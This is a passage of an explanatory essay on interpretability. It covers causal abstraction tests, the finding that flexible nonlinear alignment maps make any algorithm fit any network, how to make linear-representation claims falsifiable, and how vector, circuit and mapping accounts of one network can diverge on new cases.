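Causal abstraction makes precise the claim that a network carries out a certain algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) starts from the point that we already know every low-level fact about a network, because we can list its weights and activations. But we lack a simpler description that people can understand and that is still faithful to the network. The theory tests such a description by checking whether interventions on it have the same effects as corresponding interventions on the network.

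For "warmer than", the algorithm might look up two temperatures, t₁ and t₂, and answer "first" if t₁ is higher. The test then works like this:

1. Run the algorithm on "icy water or 15 °C". It has t₁ = 1 and t₂ = 15, so it answers "second".
2. Run it on "boiling water or 8 °C", which gives t₁ = 100. Copy this value into the first run. The algorithm now compares 100 with 15 and answers "first".
3. Run the network on the same two questions, and copy whatever part of its activations supposedly holds t₁ from the second run into the first.
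4. Check whether the network also switches to "first".

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of questions and report how often the network and the algorithm agree. They specify which part of the activation vector holds t₁ by using an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the vector into new coordinates. They swap the coordinates assigned to t₁ and convert the result back. This amounts to patching a subspace if the map is a rotation, but the test stops being informative if the map can be any reversible function.

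Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task can then pass the test on any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activation vectors, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
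- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can identify the input from the activation vector, compute t₁ itself, and store it in the assigned coordinates. After the swap, it can convert the coordinates back into any activation vector that produces the required answer, so the map does the comparison and the network only outputs the result. This resembles the earlier objection that we can always match two sets of equal size if we may choose the relations afterwards.

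The experiments went further than the theorem, because the maps also worked on networks that couldn't do the task. The task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to", after a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm perfectly matched Pythia language models whose weights were random. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map was almost perfect throughout training. A linear map's accuracy followed the model's own performance much more closely.

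Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this last result favours linear maps, but say they can't justify it formally. Requiring linear maps also means assuming part of the vector account before testing it. A linear map may miss a concept that the network stores in some other way, though a flexible map may find a concept whether or not it is there.

Testing on new material helps, since the learned map mostly failed when the training and test sentences used different names. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists other precautions, such as assigning separate groups of components to different variables and intervening on several variables at once, but says they reduce the problem without eliminating it.

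### Making a claim specific enough to fail

In their survey of the linear representation hypothesis, Lee and colleagues argue that if the hypothesis is only that *some* features are directions, no counterexample can refute it, because a defender can reply that the feature tested wasn't one of them. Confirmations also don't accumulate as they would in physics, because researchers keep replacing the models they study.

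Statistical tests don't solve this, in their view. A test might reject the hypothesis that the activation vectors follow a particular random distribution, but that wouldn't show that the network organises them by linear features.

Their solution is the one mentioned earlier, to fix the model, layer, feature and dataset, because only then can a claim fail. The feature y is linearly represented at that layer if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

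average loss of (W·h(x) + b) as an estimate of y(x) ≤ ε,

where h(x) is the activation vector for input x, the average is over the dataset, and ε is the error we are willing to accept. "Gemma represents warmth linearly" is too vague to test. "At layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, a linear probe can estimate the temperature of the water in these sentences to within five degrees" could turn out to be false.

The dataset also needs items held out from fitting the probe, since a linear map can fit a few vectors to almost any targets.

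Circuits and mappings need the same treatment, with some additions. A claim about a circuit should specify the components, the operation they perform and the inputs they handle. Researchers should also state how they remove the rest of the network, since the gender circuit of Bushnaq and colleagues needed six pieces under one method and 150 under another. A claim about a mapping should specify both domains and their layers, the relations the map must preserve, how items are paired and which kinds of map are allowed. As with features, researchers should test separately whether the match exists and whether the network uses it.

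### One network, three descriptions

The three accounts might not be rivals, because all three could describe the same network. For example, a network could have one attention head that matches a water word to its temperature. The head copies the word's vector s to the position of a special symbol, which has the vector f, and the sum s + f is close to the vector for the right temperature. The analogy network that Minegishi and colleagues trained seems to work much like this.

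All three accounts describe this network correctly. It has a vector, f, that stands for "the temperature of", a small circuit that copies one vector and adds it to another, and a mapping, x → x + f, that takes each water word to its temperature. Removing f, ablating the head or disrupting the map would each stop the network from finding temperatures.

One could therefore treat the three accounts as equivalent and use whichever is most convenient. Work on causal abstraction lends this view some support. Geiger and colleagues express steering, ablation and circuit analysis in a single formal language, and Sutter and colleagues cite a result by Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) that several algorithms can fit the same network. If two descriptions predict the same result for every intervention we perform, it isn't obvious what is left to dispute.

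But the descriptions can agree about every case we have tried and still disagree about new ones:

- **A new item.** Let f be (5, 0), and let the items at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) have counterparts at (5, 0), (6, 0) and (5, 2). A new item lies at (2, 2), and the item with the same relations in the other domain is at (7, 5). Adding f gives (7, 2), which is closer to (5, 2), so the vector description predicts a mistake. If the mapping description means that the network finds the item with the same role, it predicts the right answer.
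- **A new sentence.** If the word comes much earlier in the text, the head may no longer attend to it. The circuit description predicts failure, although f and the arrangement of the items are unchanged.
- **A new domain.** The vector f says nothing about how to get from water words to soups. The circuit description suggests that the same head could do this with a different symbol. The mapping description adds that one symbol will work for all the items only if soups have a suitable arrangement.

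These descriptions are incomplete, and full accounts of the circuit and the mapping would give the same predictions. The full account of the circuit would include f, the positions of all the items and the rule for where the head attends, which we could write down for a network with one head. For a language model, researchers have to extrapolate from a short description, such as "it adds a vector" or "it matches the roles". In practice, the accounts conflict when they lead researchers to expect different behaviour on cases they haven't tested.
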